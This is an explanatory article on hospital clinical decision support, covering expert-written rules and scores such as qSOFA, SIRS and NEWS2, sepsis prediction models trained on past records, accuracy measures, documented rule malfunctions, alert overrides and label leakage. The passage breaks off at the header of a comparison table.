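# Rule-based, record-trained and sensor-driven clinical decision support: what each can detect in stored and in live data

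## Three kinds of warning software and the data they read

Clinical decision support (CDS) is software that gives clinicians warnings, scores or advice about a particular patient. Hospitals use it to catch prescribing errors, to find patients whose condition is worsening, and to prompt tests or treatments. Most CDS draws on the electronic health record (EHR), the hospital's working database of orders, results, measurements and notes, but some reads data directly from bedside monitors. *Artificial intelligence‐based clinical decision support in modern medical physics* quotes a definition by Wyatt and Spiegelhalter that requires the software to use at least two items of patient data to produce advice about the case at hand.

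A rule-based system issues a warning when a patient's data meet conditions that people wrote in advance. For example, if a doctor orders amoxicillin for a patient whose record lists a penicillin allergy, a drug-allergy alert appears because a rule places amoxicillin in the penicillin family. Doctors often override these alerts. *An overview of clinical decision support systems* (Sutton, Pincock et al., 2020) describes such rules as IF-THEN statements. Point scores are also rule-based. Experts might assign two points to a fast pulse and three to low oxygen, and the software adds them up. Both kinds of rule depend on the relevant data being entered. The paper describes an alert meant to prompt vaccination in patients without a spleen. The alert searched each patient's problem list for a splenectomy, but the operation was missing from the list for 71% of the patients whose records mentioned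 one.

A sepsis risk score is one example of a record-trained model. Sepsis is organ failure brought on by infection, and hospitals want to catch it early. Every 15 minutes, the software uses a formula to calculate a score from each patient's latest vital signs, laboratory results and other entries, then records it. If the score is above a chosen threshold, the software alerts a nurse or doctor. A computer, rather than an expert, set the weights in the formula by adjusting them on past EHR data until patients who developed sepsis tended to get higher scores than those who did not.

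A sensor-driven system reads a continuous or near-continuous signal from a monitor or wearable device. In major operations, for example, anaesthetists often place a thin catheter in an artery, and a pressure sensor on the line records how blood pressure rises and falls with each heartbeat. Software in the monitor can analyse the shape of each beat and warn that the patient's blood pressure is about to drop.

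The earliest systems were separate from the hospital's records. *Biomedical Informatics for Computer-Aided Decision Support Systems* dates AAPhelp, a Leeds University program for diagnosing acute abdominal pain, to 1971. MYCIN followed at Stanford in the mid-1970s. It gave advice on meningitis and on bacteria in the blood, but physicians had to answer a series of questions and supply the laboratory results, as *A Multimedia Interactive Education System for Prostate Cancer Patients* describes. According to the textbook chapter *Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2003), most diagnostic programs of that first decade were never used outside the research laboratory, and much of the early reluctance came from the extra work they made for busy people. The HELP system, which the chapter dates to 1980, avoided that problem because it was a whole hospital information system with decision rules built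 in. A rule could run automatically when someone entered new data, as today's alerts do. CDS spread as hospitals adopted EHRs and electronic ordering with US government funding. Sutton and colleagues cite an estimate that 41% of US hospitals with an EHR also had CDS in 2013.

Rule-based software still dominates some fields, such as antibiotic prescribing. *Computerized decision support for antimicrobial prescribing* (Bosetti, Grant and Catho, 2025) describes learned systems in that field as mostly experimental. Learned systems are further along in sepsis, where the medical-record vendor Epic has sold a record-trained model since 2018.

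### Written or learned, stored or live

"Rule-based" and "record-trained" describe how the software turns data into an output, while "sensor-driven" describes where the data come from. A sensor-driven system can therefore also be rule-based or record-trained. For example, a monitor that reads an arterial trace can generate warnings using either limits set by an engineer or weights fitted to old traces. Anyone who confuses the method with the data source may credit machine learning with an advantage that came from a richer signal, or blame it for a fault in the data.

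The data may be stored or live, and intermittent or continuous. Stored data describe patients whose outcomes the researcher can already look up, while live data arrive while the patient is still being treated. A ward nurse measures blood pressure intermittently, perhaps every four hours, whereas an arterial line measures it continuously, with every heartbeat. Recalculating a score more frequently does not make its data continuous. If the software scores a patient every 15 minutes but the nurse measures blood pressure every four hours, sixteen consecutive scores use the same reading.

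Every combination exists:

| Data | Written rules | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|
| Stored, intermittent | Sepsis criteria applied to old hospital records | A mortality model tested on archived intensive-care records |
| Stored, continuous | An alarm limit replayed over recorded monitor traces | A blood-pressure model fitted to recorded arterial traces |
| Live, intermittent | A drug-allergy check at the moment of ordering | A sepsis risk score recomputed every 15 minutes |
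| Live, continuous | An expert system attached to a heart monitor or oxygen sensor | A warning of low blood pressure computed from the arterial trace during surgery |

Researchers test expert rules by running them on stored data. *The Third International Consensus Definitions for Sepsis and Septic Shock (Sepsis-3)* (Singer, Deutschman and colleagues, 2016) reports a test of several expert-written scores, drawing on the records of 1.3 million hospital encounters in and around Pittsburgh. Learning from live signals dates back to at least 1997. *Clinical Decision Support Systems* mentions a program from that year that collected patient data during heart bypass operations and used them to build models of normal and abnormal heart function.

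Some machine-learning systems keep adapting to new data, as Bosetti and colleagues write of such systems in general, but developers can also fit the weights once and freeze them. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of the updated SOFA-2 score on sepsis diagnosis and prognosis*, fitted their models on 29,241 intensive-care patients with sepsis, then tested them on 12,209 others whose data had not been used in the fitting.

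That test was a retrospective evaluation, which uses stored data with known outcomes. In a live evaluation, the software scores patients as their data arrive, before anyone knows their outcomes. Hospitals can run a live evaluation in silent mode, which hides the output from clinicians. Bosetti and colleagues found mostly retrospective evidence for learned systems in antibiotic prescribing.

### Detecting a condition and predicting one

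Detecting a condition means establishing that the patient has it now, while predicting it means estimating the chance that it will appear within a stated period, such as the next six hours. The allergy alert is a detection because the conflict between the order and the allergy exists when the alert appears, and a pharmacist can confirm it immediately. A warning that blood pressure will fall in the next ten minutes is a prediction, and nobody can confirm it at the time. If the anaesthetist gives a drug and the pressure holds, the record doesn't show whether the drug prevented a fall or the pressure would have held anyway.

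Predicting sepsis is hard to distinguish from detecting it, because the illness develops over hours and has no clear starting point. An alert that comes an hour before the doctor's diagnosis may have predicted sepsis or detected sepsis that was already present but that everyone had missed, and a developer can describe it either way.

### Measures of accuracy

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 50 have sepsis. Software flags 135 patients, 40 with sepsis and 95 without.

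Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the software flags (40 of 50, or 80%). Specificity is the share of non-cases that it does not flag (855 of 950, or 90%). Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alerts that are correct (40 of 135, or about 30%), which is what a nurse responding to them experiences. PPV depends heavily on how common the condition is. If only 10 of the 1,000 patients had sepsis, software with the same sensitivity and specificity would raise 8 correct alerts and 99 false ones, a PPV of about 7%.

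All three figures depend on the threshold. Lowering it raises sensitivity and reduces specificity. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a threshold, because it measures only how well the scores rank patients. An AUROC of 0.80 means that if one patient with the condition and one without are picked at random, the patient with the condition has the higher score 80% of the time. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Papers favour the AUROC because a single number makes systems easy to compare, although it also changes depending on whether the evaluator counts each patient once or every score separately. It does not show how many false alarms a ward will get.

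Lead time is the interval between an alert and the event it warns of, so it depends on which event is chosen. Suppose a doctor orders blood cultures at 7:30, the alert comes at 8:00, and the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis at 10:00. The alert is two hours early if measured against the criteria, but half an hour late if measured against clinician recognition, which is the first recorded sign that staff suspected the condition.

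### Sepsis, a target without a test

Most infections do not lead to sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs and can kill the patient. In *Surviving Sepsis Campaign*, the international treatment guideline, Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues (2026) report about 49 million cases of sepsis and 13 million deaths from it a year.

For 25 years, doctors identified sepsis mainly by signs of inflammation. The SIRS criteria (systemic inflammatory response syndrome) required two of four signs: an abnormal temperature, a fast pulse, fast breathing, or an abnormal white cell count. Many hospital patients meet two of these without any infection. Even among patients with suspected infection, the criteria do a poor job of separating the gravely ill from the rest. In *A Comparative Evaluation of SIRS, NEWS2, SOFA, and the Novel SOFA-2 Score*, SIRS flagged about 92 of every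 100 patients who died within 28 days (a sensitivity of 91.84%) and about 59 of every 100 who survived (a specificity of 41.33%).

Singer and colleagues shifted the emphasis from inflammation to failing organs. Their definition, Sepsis-3, requires a suspected infection and a rise of two or more points in the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) score. SOFA gives 0 to 4 points to each of six systems: lungs, blood clotting, liver, circulation, brain and kidneys. If a patient's creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys clear from the blood, climbs from 1.0 to 2.1 milligrams per decilitre, the kidney score goes from 0 to 2. That rise alone meets the definition if the patient also has a suspected infection. Patients with suspected infection and a score of two or more have roughly a 10% risk of dying in hospital. The 2026 guideline keeps this definition.

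Singer and colleagues state that no gold standard test for sepsis exists, and neither half of the definition tests for it directly. The SOFA score measures organ failure, and software that adds up the points cannot tell whether infection caused it. The other half, suspected infection, records what staff did. In the Pittsburgh data, a patient counted as having a suspected infection if someone had taken body fluid for culture and given antibiotics. A patient whose infection nobody noticed therefore could not count as septic, however ill, and if software caught such a patient, its alert would count as a false alarm. A model trained on such labels learns partly to predict what doctors will do.

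The time of onset is also uncertain. Zhu and colleagues, following the usual reading of Sepsis-3, looked for the two-point rise in a window from 48 hours before the suspicion of infection to 24 hours after it. The official onset can therefore fall on Monday because a doctor ordered cultures on Tuesday. A researcher can work this out from stored data, but nobody could have known it on Monday. Missing tests also matter, because Zhu and colleagues scored an organ as healthy when the patient had no earlier value for the relevant measurement, as the SOFA convention allows.

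Experienced doctors disagree about doubtful cases of sepsis. Rhee, Kadri and colleagues (2016), in *Diagnosing sepsis is subjective and highly variable*, asked 94 physicians, most of them intensive-care specialists, to classify the same five written cases, which included each patient's later course in hospital. Their agreement was 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. One case was an obvious control, and without it the figure fell to 0.11. For a patient with suspected pneumonia, a history of heart failure, and shock, 34% of the physicians chose septic shock and 46% chose a label that did not count as sepsis. Those who felt surest of the definitions agreed no better than the others. Only about one in six of the doctors contacted replied, and the survey used categories that Sepsis-3 has since replaced. But much of the disagreement was about whether the patient had an infection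 and whether it had caused the organ failure, and Sepsis-3 leaves both questions to judgement. Prescott and colleagues acknowledge this uncertainty in their guideline, which sorts patients into definite, probable, possible and unlikely sepsis, whereas software developers usually train and test against a yes-or-no label.

The score used to check sepsis models also changes. A revised version, SOFA-2, appeared in October 2025, and Zhu and colleagues applied the old and new versions to 74,615 intensive-care patients with suspected infection. The two versions agreed on whether a patient had sepsis in 89.62% of cases. When both identified sepsis, they placed its onset in the same hour only 61% of the time. Between 8% and 9% of the patients on whom they disagreed died in intensive care, against 6.7% of those whom neither version flagged. A hospital that switched to the new score could therefore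 see its sepsis model's measured accuracy and lead time change, even if the model itself stayed the same.

Other targets are easier to define than sepsis. *Early Prediction of Sepsis in the ICU Using Machine Learning* contrasts sepsis with death in hospital, which occurs at different rates in different places but means the same thing everywhere. Monitors record blood pressure during surgery, so once researchers agree on a cut-off and a duration for low pressure, they can find every episode in the trace. Deterioration on an ordinary ward is harder to define than these but easier than sepsis. Studies usually count deaths and cardiac arrests, which are hard to dispute, along with transfers to intensive care, which depend on a doctor's decision and a free bed.

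## Rules and scores written by experts

### The parts of a rule

A rule in a hospital's software has a trigger, a data lookup, some logic and an action. The trigger is an event, such as a doctor signing an order, that makes the software run the rule. The software then looks up the data the rule needs and compares them with the written conditions. If the data meet the conditions, the rule "fires" and the software takes the action, which is usually to show a message.

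Amiodarone, a drug for irregular heartbeats, often makes the thyroid gland underactive. Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston therefore wants patients on the drug to have a thyroid test every year. Its software team wrote a reminder, which Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) describe in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*. Written out, it works like this:

1. Trigger: someone opens or changes the patient's chart.
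2. Lookup: the software reads the patient's medication list, the date each drug was started, and the date of the latest test for thyroid-stimulating hormone (TSH).
3. Logic: the list contains drug code 40 (amiodarone), AND the patient started it at least a year ago, AND the record holds no TSH result from the past year.
4. Action: a reminder appears, suggesting a TSH test.

All three conditions in the logic must hold. A patient who has taken amiodarone for eleven months gets no reminder, and neither does one who had the test ten months ago. The software compares code numbers, so the rule works only as long as 40 is the hospital's code for amiodarone.

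Rules about drug interactions follow a more uniform pattern. Partners HealthCare, the hospital group that includes the Brigham, had about 2,800 of them when Zhou, Karipineni and colleagues (2012) reviewed its rule-writing tools in *A study of diverse clinical decision support rule authoring environments*. Each rule specifies two drugs or drug families, a message and a level of interruption. The strictest level stops the order, the middle level interrupts the doctor, and the mildest shows a message without interrupting. The rule for warfarin, a blood thinner, and sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that strengthens its effect, is at the middle level. A rule can also include a condition, such as a potassium result above a set value in the past 24 hours.

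Experts who write rules often restrict where they run, so that alerts reach only the staff who can act on them. For example, a stroke can impair swallowing, and a patient who then takes a pill by mouth may inhale it. *Agile Acceptance Test–Driven Development of Clinical Decision Support Advisories* (Basit, Baldwin and colleagues, 2018) describes an alert that a Dallas hospital wrote for this danger. The rule runs only for nurses in the emergency department, when they scan a medicine's barcode. The alert fires if the medicine is taken by mouth, nobody has recorded a swallowing test, and the record contains any of three signs of a suspected stroke. The nurse can enter the test result in the alert itself. If the nurse instead records that the patient may take medicines by mouth, the alert stays off for 24 hours.

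### Scores that add up points

Singer and colleagues introduced a point score called qSOFA (quick SOFA) along with the Sepsis-3 definition, as a bedside check for patients with suspected infection. It gives one point for each of the following:

- a breathing rate of 22 or more per minute
- a systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two numbers) of 100 mmHg or less
- an altered mental state, meaning a score below 15 on the Glasgow Coma Scale, where 15 is fully alert and oriented.

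A score of two or more should prompt staff to look for failing organs. Researchers chose these items by analysing old records, but the weights are fixed and a nurse can add up the points by hand. Hospitals have also automated the score, and the SCREEN trial in Saudi Arabia tested an alert that used it.

The older SIRS criteria require two of four signs: a temperature above 38°C or below 36°C, a pulse above 90, a breathing rate above 20 (or low carbon dioxide in the blood), and a white cell count above 12,000 or below 4,000 per microlitre (or many immature white cells).

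NEWS2, the second version of the National Early Warning Score, covers deterioration from any cause. The Royal College of Physicians in London published it in 2017. It grades each measurement by how far it is from normal:

| Measurement | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 12–20 | 9–11 | 21–24 | 8 or fewer; 25 or more |
| Oxygen saturation (%) | 96 or more | 94–95 | 92–93 | 91 or less |
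| Extra oxygen | No | | Yes | |
| Systolic pressure (mmHg) | 111–219 | 101–110 | 91–100 | 90 or less; 220 or more |
| Pulse per minute | 51–90 | 41–50; 91–110 | 111–130 | 40 or less; 131 or more |
| Consciousness | Alert | | | Newly confused, or not fully awake |
| Temperature (°C) | 36.1–38.0 | 35.1–36.0; 38.1–39.0 | 39.1 or more | 35.0 or less |

A separate oxygen scale applies to patients whose lungs retain carbon dioxide, because too much oxygen can harm them.

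The total determines the response. At 0, nurses repeat the measurements at least every 12 hours. At 1 to 4, they repeat them every four to six hours, and a registered nurse decides whether the patient needs more care. At 5 or 6, they repeat them hourly, and a doctor or other clinician trained in acute illness reviews the patient urgently. If any single measurement scores 3, nurses also check hourly, and the ward's doctors review the patient urgently. At 7 or more, the patient needs continuous monitoring and an emergency assessment by a team with critical-care skills.

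The three scores can disagree about the same patient. Suppose a woman is recovering from bowel surgery and an infection is developing:

| | 08:00 | 12:00 | 16:00 | 20:00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 14 | 18 | 20 | 21 |
| Systolic pressure (mmHg) | 138 | 122 | 110 | 101 |
| Mental state | Alert | Alert | Alert, a little slow | Alert, slower, still oriented |
| Pulse per minute | 76 | 92 | 104 | 110 |
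| Oxygen saturation, no extra oxygen (%) | 98 | 96 | 95 | 94 |
| Temperature (°C) | 36.9 | 37.8 | 38.2 | 38.6 |
| qSOFA | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SIRS signs | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| NEWS2 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 6 |

The patient's breathing, blood pressure and mental state all worsen over twelve hours, but her qSOFA score stays at 0. It would rise to 2 if she took one more breath a minute and her blood pressure fell by another 1 mmHg. She meets the SIRS criteria at 16:00, and by 20:00 her NEWS2 score is high enough to require an urgent review.

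NEWS2 can miss large changes in a patient because its bands are the same for everyone. If a man's systolic pressure is usually 180 and it drops to 111, he scores 0 for blood pressure both before and after. His breathing rate could also rise from 12 to 20 and his pulse from 55 to 90 without adding a point.

### What rules detect and what they miss

Rules work best for hazards that someone already knows about and that the record stores as codes, and they need no past cases to learn from. For example, *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) mentions one hospital's rule that warns staff against giving certain other anaesthetics within 96 hours of liposomal bupivacaine, a long-acting local anaesthetic. Even a large hospital might have too few patients harmed by this combination for a computer to find the pattern in its records,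 but a pharmacist can write the rule before anyone is harmed.

Rules miss combinations that nobody wrote down. A hospital that stocks 1,000 drugs has 499,500 possible pairs and about 166 million possible groups of three, even before accounting for the patient's age or illnesses. Separate rules can also conflict. Partners HealthCare had one set of rules that adjusted doses for poor kidney function and another that adjusted them for old age. Zhou and colleagues report that when a drug appeared in both sets, a staff member had to decide manually which rule to use, even though many elderly patients have poor kidney function.

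Most rules also miss trends, because they compare the latest value with a fixed limit. Alarms on bedside monitors often have the same weakness. A rule can cover a trend, such as a drop in blood pressure of 30 mmHg within eight hours, but it will still miss a drop of 29.

Finally, a rule cannot use information that nobody entered as a code. In the example above, a nurse might type "slower to answer than this morning" into the notes, which would change none of the three scores. Drug-allergy rules have the same problem because they depend on the patient's allergy list. In *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*, Légat, Van Laere and colleagues (2018) reviewed 69 articles on these systems and found that allergy records were often incomplete or wrong. In one study, 55 patients who had tested negative for penicillin allergy returned within a year, and staff recorded the allergy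 again for 20 of them without good reason. An allergy rule working as written would give a false warning for those 20 patients.

Software that extracts facts from typed notes could fill some of these gaps, although Légat and colleagues found that it was rarely used in allergy checking. Language models have since become much better at extracting such facts. A system that relied on one would no longer be purely rule-based, and its output would be harder to check.

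### Rules that break unnoticed

In November 2009, the Brigham's code for amiodarone changed from 40 to 7099. Nobody updated the thyroid rule, which kept searching for 40. At first this made no difference, because patients already on the drug kept the old code in their records and new patients would not have needed a reminder for a year. After that, the number of reminders slowly fell as new patients replaced old ones. The hospital found the fault only in February 2013, when a researcher was demonstrating the system and the reminder failed to appear for several test patients. Wright and colleagues estimate that the rule should have fired 33,293 times while the fault lasted and that 9,774 of those reminders were missed. Some of the missed reminders would have been repeats for the same patient.

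The team then plotted how often each of the hospital's 201 active alerts had fired each day and found that a reminder to test two-year-olds for lead had also stopped, for 850 days. Someone, apparently by accident, had added two conditions to the rule, one about the child's sex and one about smoking. Neither condition specified a value to match, so the software always treated both as false. The staff's change log did not mention the edit, and the team had to restore old backup tapes to find it. Similar reminders for children aged one, three and four kept working throughout.

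Other faults make a rule fire for nearly everyone. After one software upgrade at the Brigham, the record of a healthy two-month-old boy filled with reminders for mammograms, Pap smears and cholesterol tests. The hospital's alerts fired 1.24 million times during the fault, compared with an expected 381,000. On another occasion, a server restart caused a fault in a separate program that sorted drugs into classes, and it stopped classifying any drug as an antiplatelet (a drug, such as aspirin, that helps prevent clots). An unchanged rule that recommended antiplatelets for heart disease then fired for patients already taking them. It fired 94,343 times in 19 days, nearly four times the expected number.

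The Brigham was not unusual. Wright, Ai and colleagues, in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, collected 68 malfunctions from 14 sites across the United States and sorted them by cause:

| Cause | Cases |
|---|---|
| Staff built a sound design incorrectly, for example by typing the wrong age limit | 14 |
| The design itself was wrong or incomplete | 11 |
| A new code or term appeared and nobody updated the rule | 10 |
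| The record software had a defect | 10 |
| Something went wrong when staff moved rules between systems, such as from testing to live use | 7 |
| Values changed, for example from pounds to kilograms | 6 |
| An outside service failed | 4 |
| Other causes | 6 |

Another cause was a missed manual step. A hospital had to switch on its flu-vaccine reminder by hand each year, and in two separate years nobody did because the person responsible was on leave.

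In 37 of the 68 cases, the rule had been faulty since it went live, while the other 31 rules had worked at first. Users reported more than half of the malfunctions, reviews of firing counts uncovered 17, and formal testing uncovered only 5. The rule fired when it should not have in 33 cases and failed to fire when it should have in 18. Failures to fire are probably more common than these figures suggest, because users are much more likely to notice a wrong alert than a missing one. The researchers had too little information to classify the malfunctions by their effect on patients.

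These cases came mainly from interviews and voluntary reports, so they do not show how often rules malfunction. In a survey for the 2016 study, 27 of 29 chief medical information officers said their organisation had experienced at least one malfunction. Wright and colleagues did not choose a representative sample, and officers who had dealt with a malfunction may have been more likely to reply.

A rule can also break because of a change outside the hospital. Many rules use a value set, which is a list of codes that define a concept such as "drugs that help people stop smoking". One organisation had an alert for smokers who were not taking any such drug. Its value set included every product containing varenicline, which at the time came only as a tablet for quitting smoking. In 2021, US regulators approved a varenicline nasal spray for dry eyes, and the software automatically added the spray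 to the value set. The alert then did not fire for smokers who used the spray, because the rule counted it as treatment for smoking. Wright and colleagues write in their study of medication routes that one of the researchers found the fault after seeing an advertisement for the spray on Facebook.

The same kind of mistake can produce false alerts. Patients who take cyclosporine by mouth or through a vein to protect a transplanted organ must have their blood levels monitored, but cyclosporine eye drops hardly enter the bloodstream. Doctors at one site received an alert to check blood levels in patients who were using the drops. Staff found the fault by reading comments, such as "cyclosporine is eye drops!", that doctors typed when they dismissed the alert.

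### How often doctors override alerts

Doctors dismiss most drug alerts, including many that work as designed. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of interaction alerts and estimated an overall override rate of 79.8% (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%). Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%.

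Many overrides are justified. The patient may have taken both drugs safely for years, or the doctor may have no better alternative and may plan extra blood tests. In the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed, the share of inappropriate overrides ranged from 3.2% to over 90%. If doctors override 800 of 1,000 alerts, the override rate is 80% whether they wrongly dismissed 40 warnings (5% of the overrides) or 720 (90%).

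The type of alert explains some of this variation. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) compared 23 studies in which reviewers, often pharmacists, had judged doctors' decisions to override alerts. The reviewers usually accepted more than 80% of allergy overrides. For drug-interaction alerts, they accepted none in one study and more than 80% in others. For alerts about kidney function, they accepted between 12% in a study of outpatients and 87.5% in an intensive-care study. Each study wrote its own criteria for a justified override, so some of the variation may reflect the reviewers' standards. Many reviewers accepted "will monitor" as a good reason, though a doctor can select it and then not monitor the patient.

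*Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* examined whether alerts deserved doctors' attention. The software raised 39,286 alerts on 374,133 medication orders. Reviewers checked 382 alerts for 20 drugs and judged only 28 (7.3%) clinically relevant. The researchers had picked drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so the proportion among all alerts may be higher.

Overriding an alert can also be sensible when it fires at the wrong time. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes one hospital's alert that reminds doctors to check which medicines a new patient was taking at home. Pharmacists do part of this work, and the alert fires if a doctor opens the list before the pharmacists have finished.

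Hospitals worry about alert fatigue, in which frequent false or unhelpful alerts teach staff to ignore all alerts, including important ones. Researchers rarely measure it directly. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that stated how to measure it. Many researchers use the override rate instead, but a high rate may mean that doctors are right to dismiss poor alerts. Ray and colleagues argue that doctors with alert fatigue would override every type of alert at a similar rate, so doctors who dismiss some types far more often than others are probably still reading them. They suggest looking for a lasting drop, from an earlier baseline, in the rate at which staff respond appropriately.

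### Testing, repairing and pruning rules

Defenders of rules point out that staff can read them, test them and repair them quickly. The Brigham's team fixed the amiodarone reminder the day after it discovered why the rule had failed. Repairs were slower in early systems, where programmers wrote rules directly into the record software. Zhou and colleagues note that a change could take weeks or months to reach doctors. Separate rule editors have since shortened the wait.

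Staff can also test rules automatically. Before building the swallowing alert, Basit and colleagues wrote tables of how it should behave, and a program compared the finished alert with them. This comparison showed that someone had set the alert to stay off for 2 hours instead of 24, which would have sent nurses many repeat alerts. The tests for this alert took less than a second. The hospital's full set of tests made 6,126 checks on its live system in under three minutes, so staff could repeat them after every change.

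Such tests show whether a rule matches its specification, but the specification may be wrong. The Dallas team ran the swallowing alert in silent mode and found that it often failed to fire when it should have. The specification covered medicines that patients take on a schedule, whereas emergency doctors often order medicines to be given as needed. The team corrected both the specification and the rule before any nurse saw the alert.

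Hospitals can look for silent failures by tracking how often each rule fires. At one site, an outside service that checked orders for scans stopped returning results, and an alert that usually fired more than 1,000 times a day fell to zero. The failure lasted four days. No user complained, but automatic monitoring caught it. Slower changes are harder to spot. Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues (2017), in *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record*, tested a statistical method that looks for unusual changes in firing counts. The method suited 68% of the hospital's rules. For those rules, it had a sensitivity of 95% and a positive predictive value of 29%, so about seven in ten of its warnings were false, and the staff who maintain alerts could develop alert fatigue too.

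To reduce alerts, hospitals can rank them by severity and interrupt doctors only for the most serious. They can also remove alerts that rarely matter. Légat and colleagues cite a study that reduced allergy alerts by dropping those triggered by inactive ingredients. Some allergy rules check whether the patient has already taken the drug safely.

Pruning alerts can also remove useful warnings. One organisation had alerts for patients prescribed two anticoagulants, drugs that slow blood clotting and can cause dangerous bleeding if combined. It had also set its software to ignore duplicate drugs taken by different routes. This setting makes sense for an antifungal shampoo and an antifungal tablet, but it suppressed the warning when a doctor prescribed an anticoagulant injection for a patient already taking anticoagulant tablets. Wright and colleagues recommend choosing the setting drug by drug,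 which reduces needless alerts without losing that warning but gives the hospital more settings to maintain.

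## Models trained on past records

### From hospital stays to training data

A record-trained model needs no expert to write its conditions, but its developers must still decide what it should predict, how far ahead, and from which data. They make these decisions when they turn the records of past hospital stays into rows of a table.

Suppose the woman recovering from bowel surgery, whose qSOFA score stayed at 0 all day, is now a past patient in the hospital's records. A doctor ordered a lactate test for her at 19:00, then blood cultures and antibiotics at 22:00. Lactate builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen, and doctors often test for it when they suspect sepsis. The developers would proceed as follows:

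1. They choose an outcome and a way of dating it. Here the outcome is sepsis, and they date its onset to 22:00, when the doctor ordered treatment.
2. They cut the stay into time points, t. Here these are four hours apart, though many systems use an hour or 15 minutes.
3. They list the features at each t, meaning the facts available by then, such as the latest pulse or whether anyone has ordered a lactate test. Old records make this harder than it sounds, because some entries carry an earlier time than the moment when staff typed them.
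4. They choose a horizon, h, and set the label to 1 if the onset falls between t and t + h, and to 0 if it does not. Here h is six hours.

| t | Pulse | Rise in pulse since last reading | Temperature (°C) | Lactate test ordered | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 08:00 | 76 | – | 36.9 | No | 0 |
| 12:00 | 92 | 16 | 37.8 | No | 0 |
| 16:00 | 104 | 12 | 38.2 | No | 1 |
| 20:00 | 110 | 6 | 38.6 | Yes | 1 |

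The 12:00 row is labelled 0, even though the infection is already developing, because its six-hour window ends at 18:00. A patient who never has sepsis contributes only rows labelled 0. Tens of thousands of stays produce millions of rows, nearly all of them labelled 0.

The computer then fits a formula that predicts the label from the features. In logistic regression, each feature x has a weight w, and the formula adds them up and converts the total into a probability:

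z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The constant b sets the risk when every feature is zero. The computer compares the predicted risks with the labels, adjusts the weights to reduce the error, and repeats this until the error stops falling. Epic's first sepsis model, ESM v1, is a penalised logistic regression. "Penalised" means that the fitting adds a term to the error that grows with the size of the weights, so a coincidence in the training data is less likely to give a feature a large weight.

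Gradient-boosted trees replace the single sum with many small decision trees. Each tree is a short series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the pulse is above 100 and then whether the temperature is above 38°C, and each path ends in a number that counts towards z. The computer builds one tree, measures how far its predictions are from the labels, builds another tree to correct those errors, and repeats this, often for hundreds of trees. Epic's second model, ESM v2, uses gradient-boosted trees.

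Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Transferability and interpretability of the sepsis prediction models*, trained gradient-boosted trees and a neural network for use in a Shanghai intensive-care unit. The training data came from a Boston hospital's public database and covered 1,057 patients with sepsis and 5,834 without. For each hour, they calculated the maximum, average, median and minimum of 78 variables, filling gaps with the nearest earlier value or a preset default. The models predicted the onset of sepsis, as defined by Sepsis-3, one to five hours ahead. The trees reached an AUROC of 0.98 on Boston patients but only 0.82 to 0.86 on old records from Shanghai. Further training on Shanghai patients, and averaging the trees with the neural network, raised the figure to 0.94. The original training had evidently picked up patterns specific to the Boston hospital's practices and patients,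 as well as the course of the disease.

### What a fitted model can find

A model can combine signs that mean little individually. Suppose that in one fitted model b is −4.6, which corresponds to a risk of 1%. The model adds 0.8 for a temperature above 38°C, 0.7 for a pulse above 100, 0.6 if the pulse has risen by at least 20 in eight hours, and 0.5 if breathing has quickened by at least five breaths a minute in the same period. The woman in the example meets all four conditions at 16:00. Her total is −2.0, a risk of 12%, while her qSOFA score is still 0. NEWS2 also adds up mild abnormalities, but it uses seven current measurements with weights that a committee chose. A model can use hundreds of features, including trends such as the changes in pulse and breathing in this example.

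Trees can also let the meaning of one feature depend on another. A pulse of 95 is unremarkable in most patients after surgery, but more worrying in one who takes a beta blocker, which slows the heart. An expert could write a rule for that pair, but a computer can search for thousands of such pairs if the records contain enough cases.

Records of which tests staff ordered, and when, also carry information. RNZCGP's *Biases in electronic health record data*, a summary from New Zealand's college of general practitioners, describes a study of 272 laboratory tests. For 233 of them, whether the test was ordered was associated with the patient's chance of surviving three years, regardless of the result. The researchers could compare timing with results for 174 tests, and for 118 of those, the timing of the order predicted survival better than the result did. Staff take routine blood samples in the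 morning, so a sample taken at 3 a.m. usually means that someone is worried. *Machine learning for patient risk stratification* (Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) cites the finding that patients with a normal white cell count from a sample taken at an unusual time were, on average, less likely to survive three years than patients with an abnormal count.

### Orders that reveal a doctor's suspicion

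The same patterns can make a model look far more useful than it is. In the table above, only the 20:00 row has a lactate order. If doctors order lactate for most patients with suspected sepsis, the fitted model will give that order a large weight, and the woman's score will jump soon after 19:00. On stored data this looks like a good prediction because it comes hours before the onset at 22:00, but on the ward the alert would go to a doctor who already suspects sepsis and has just ordered a test for it.

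This is a form of leakage, which means that the data contain information that would not exist, or would not help, at the moment of use. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues tested how much accuracy a model could get from staff behaviour alone. They trained neural networks on 42.9 million admissions to 973 US hospitals, using each patient's basic details and the list of charges from the first day. The charges showed which tests, drugs and procedures the patient had received, but included no test results, blood pressures or other measurements. The researchers compared their networks with published models that used full records:

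| Outcome | AUROC, charges and basic details | AUROC, full records |
|---|---|---|
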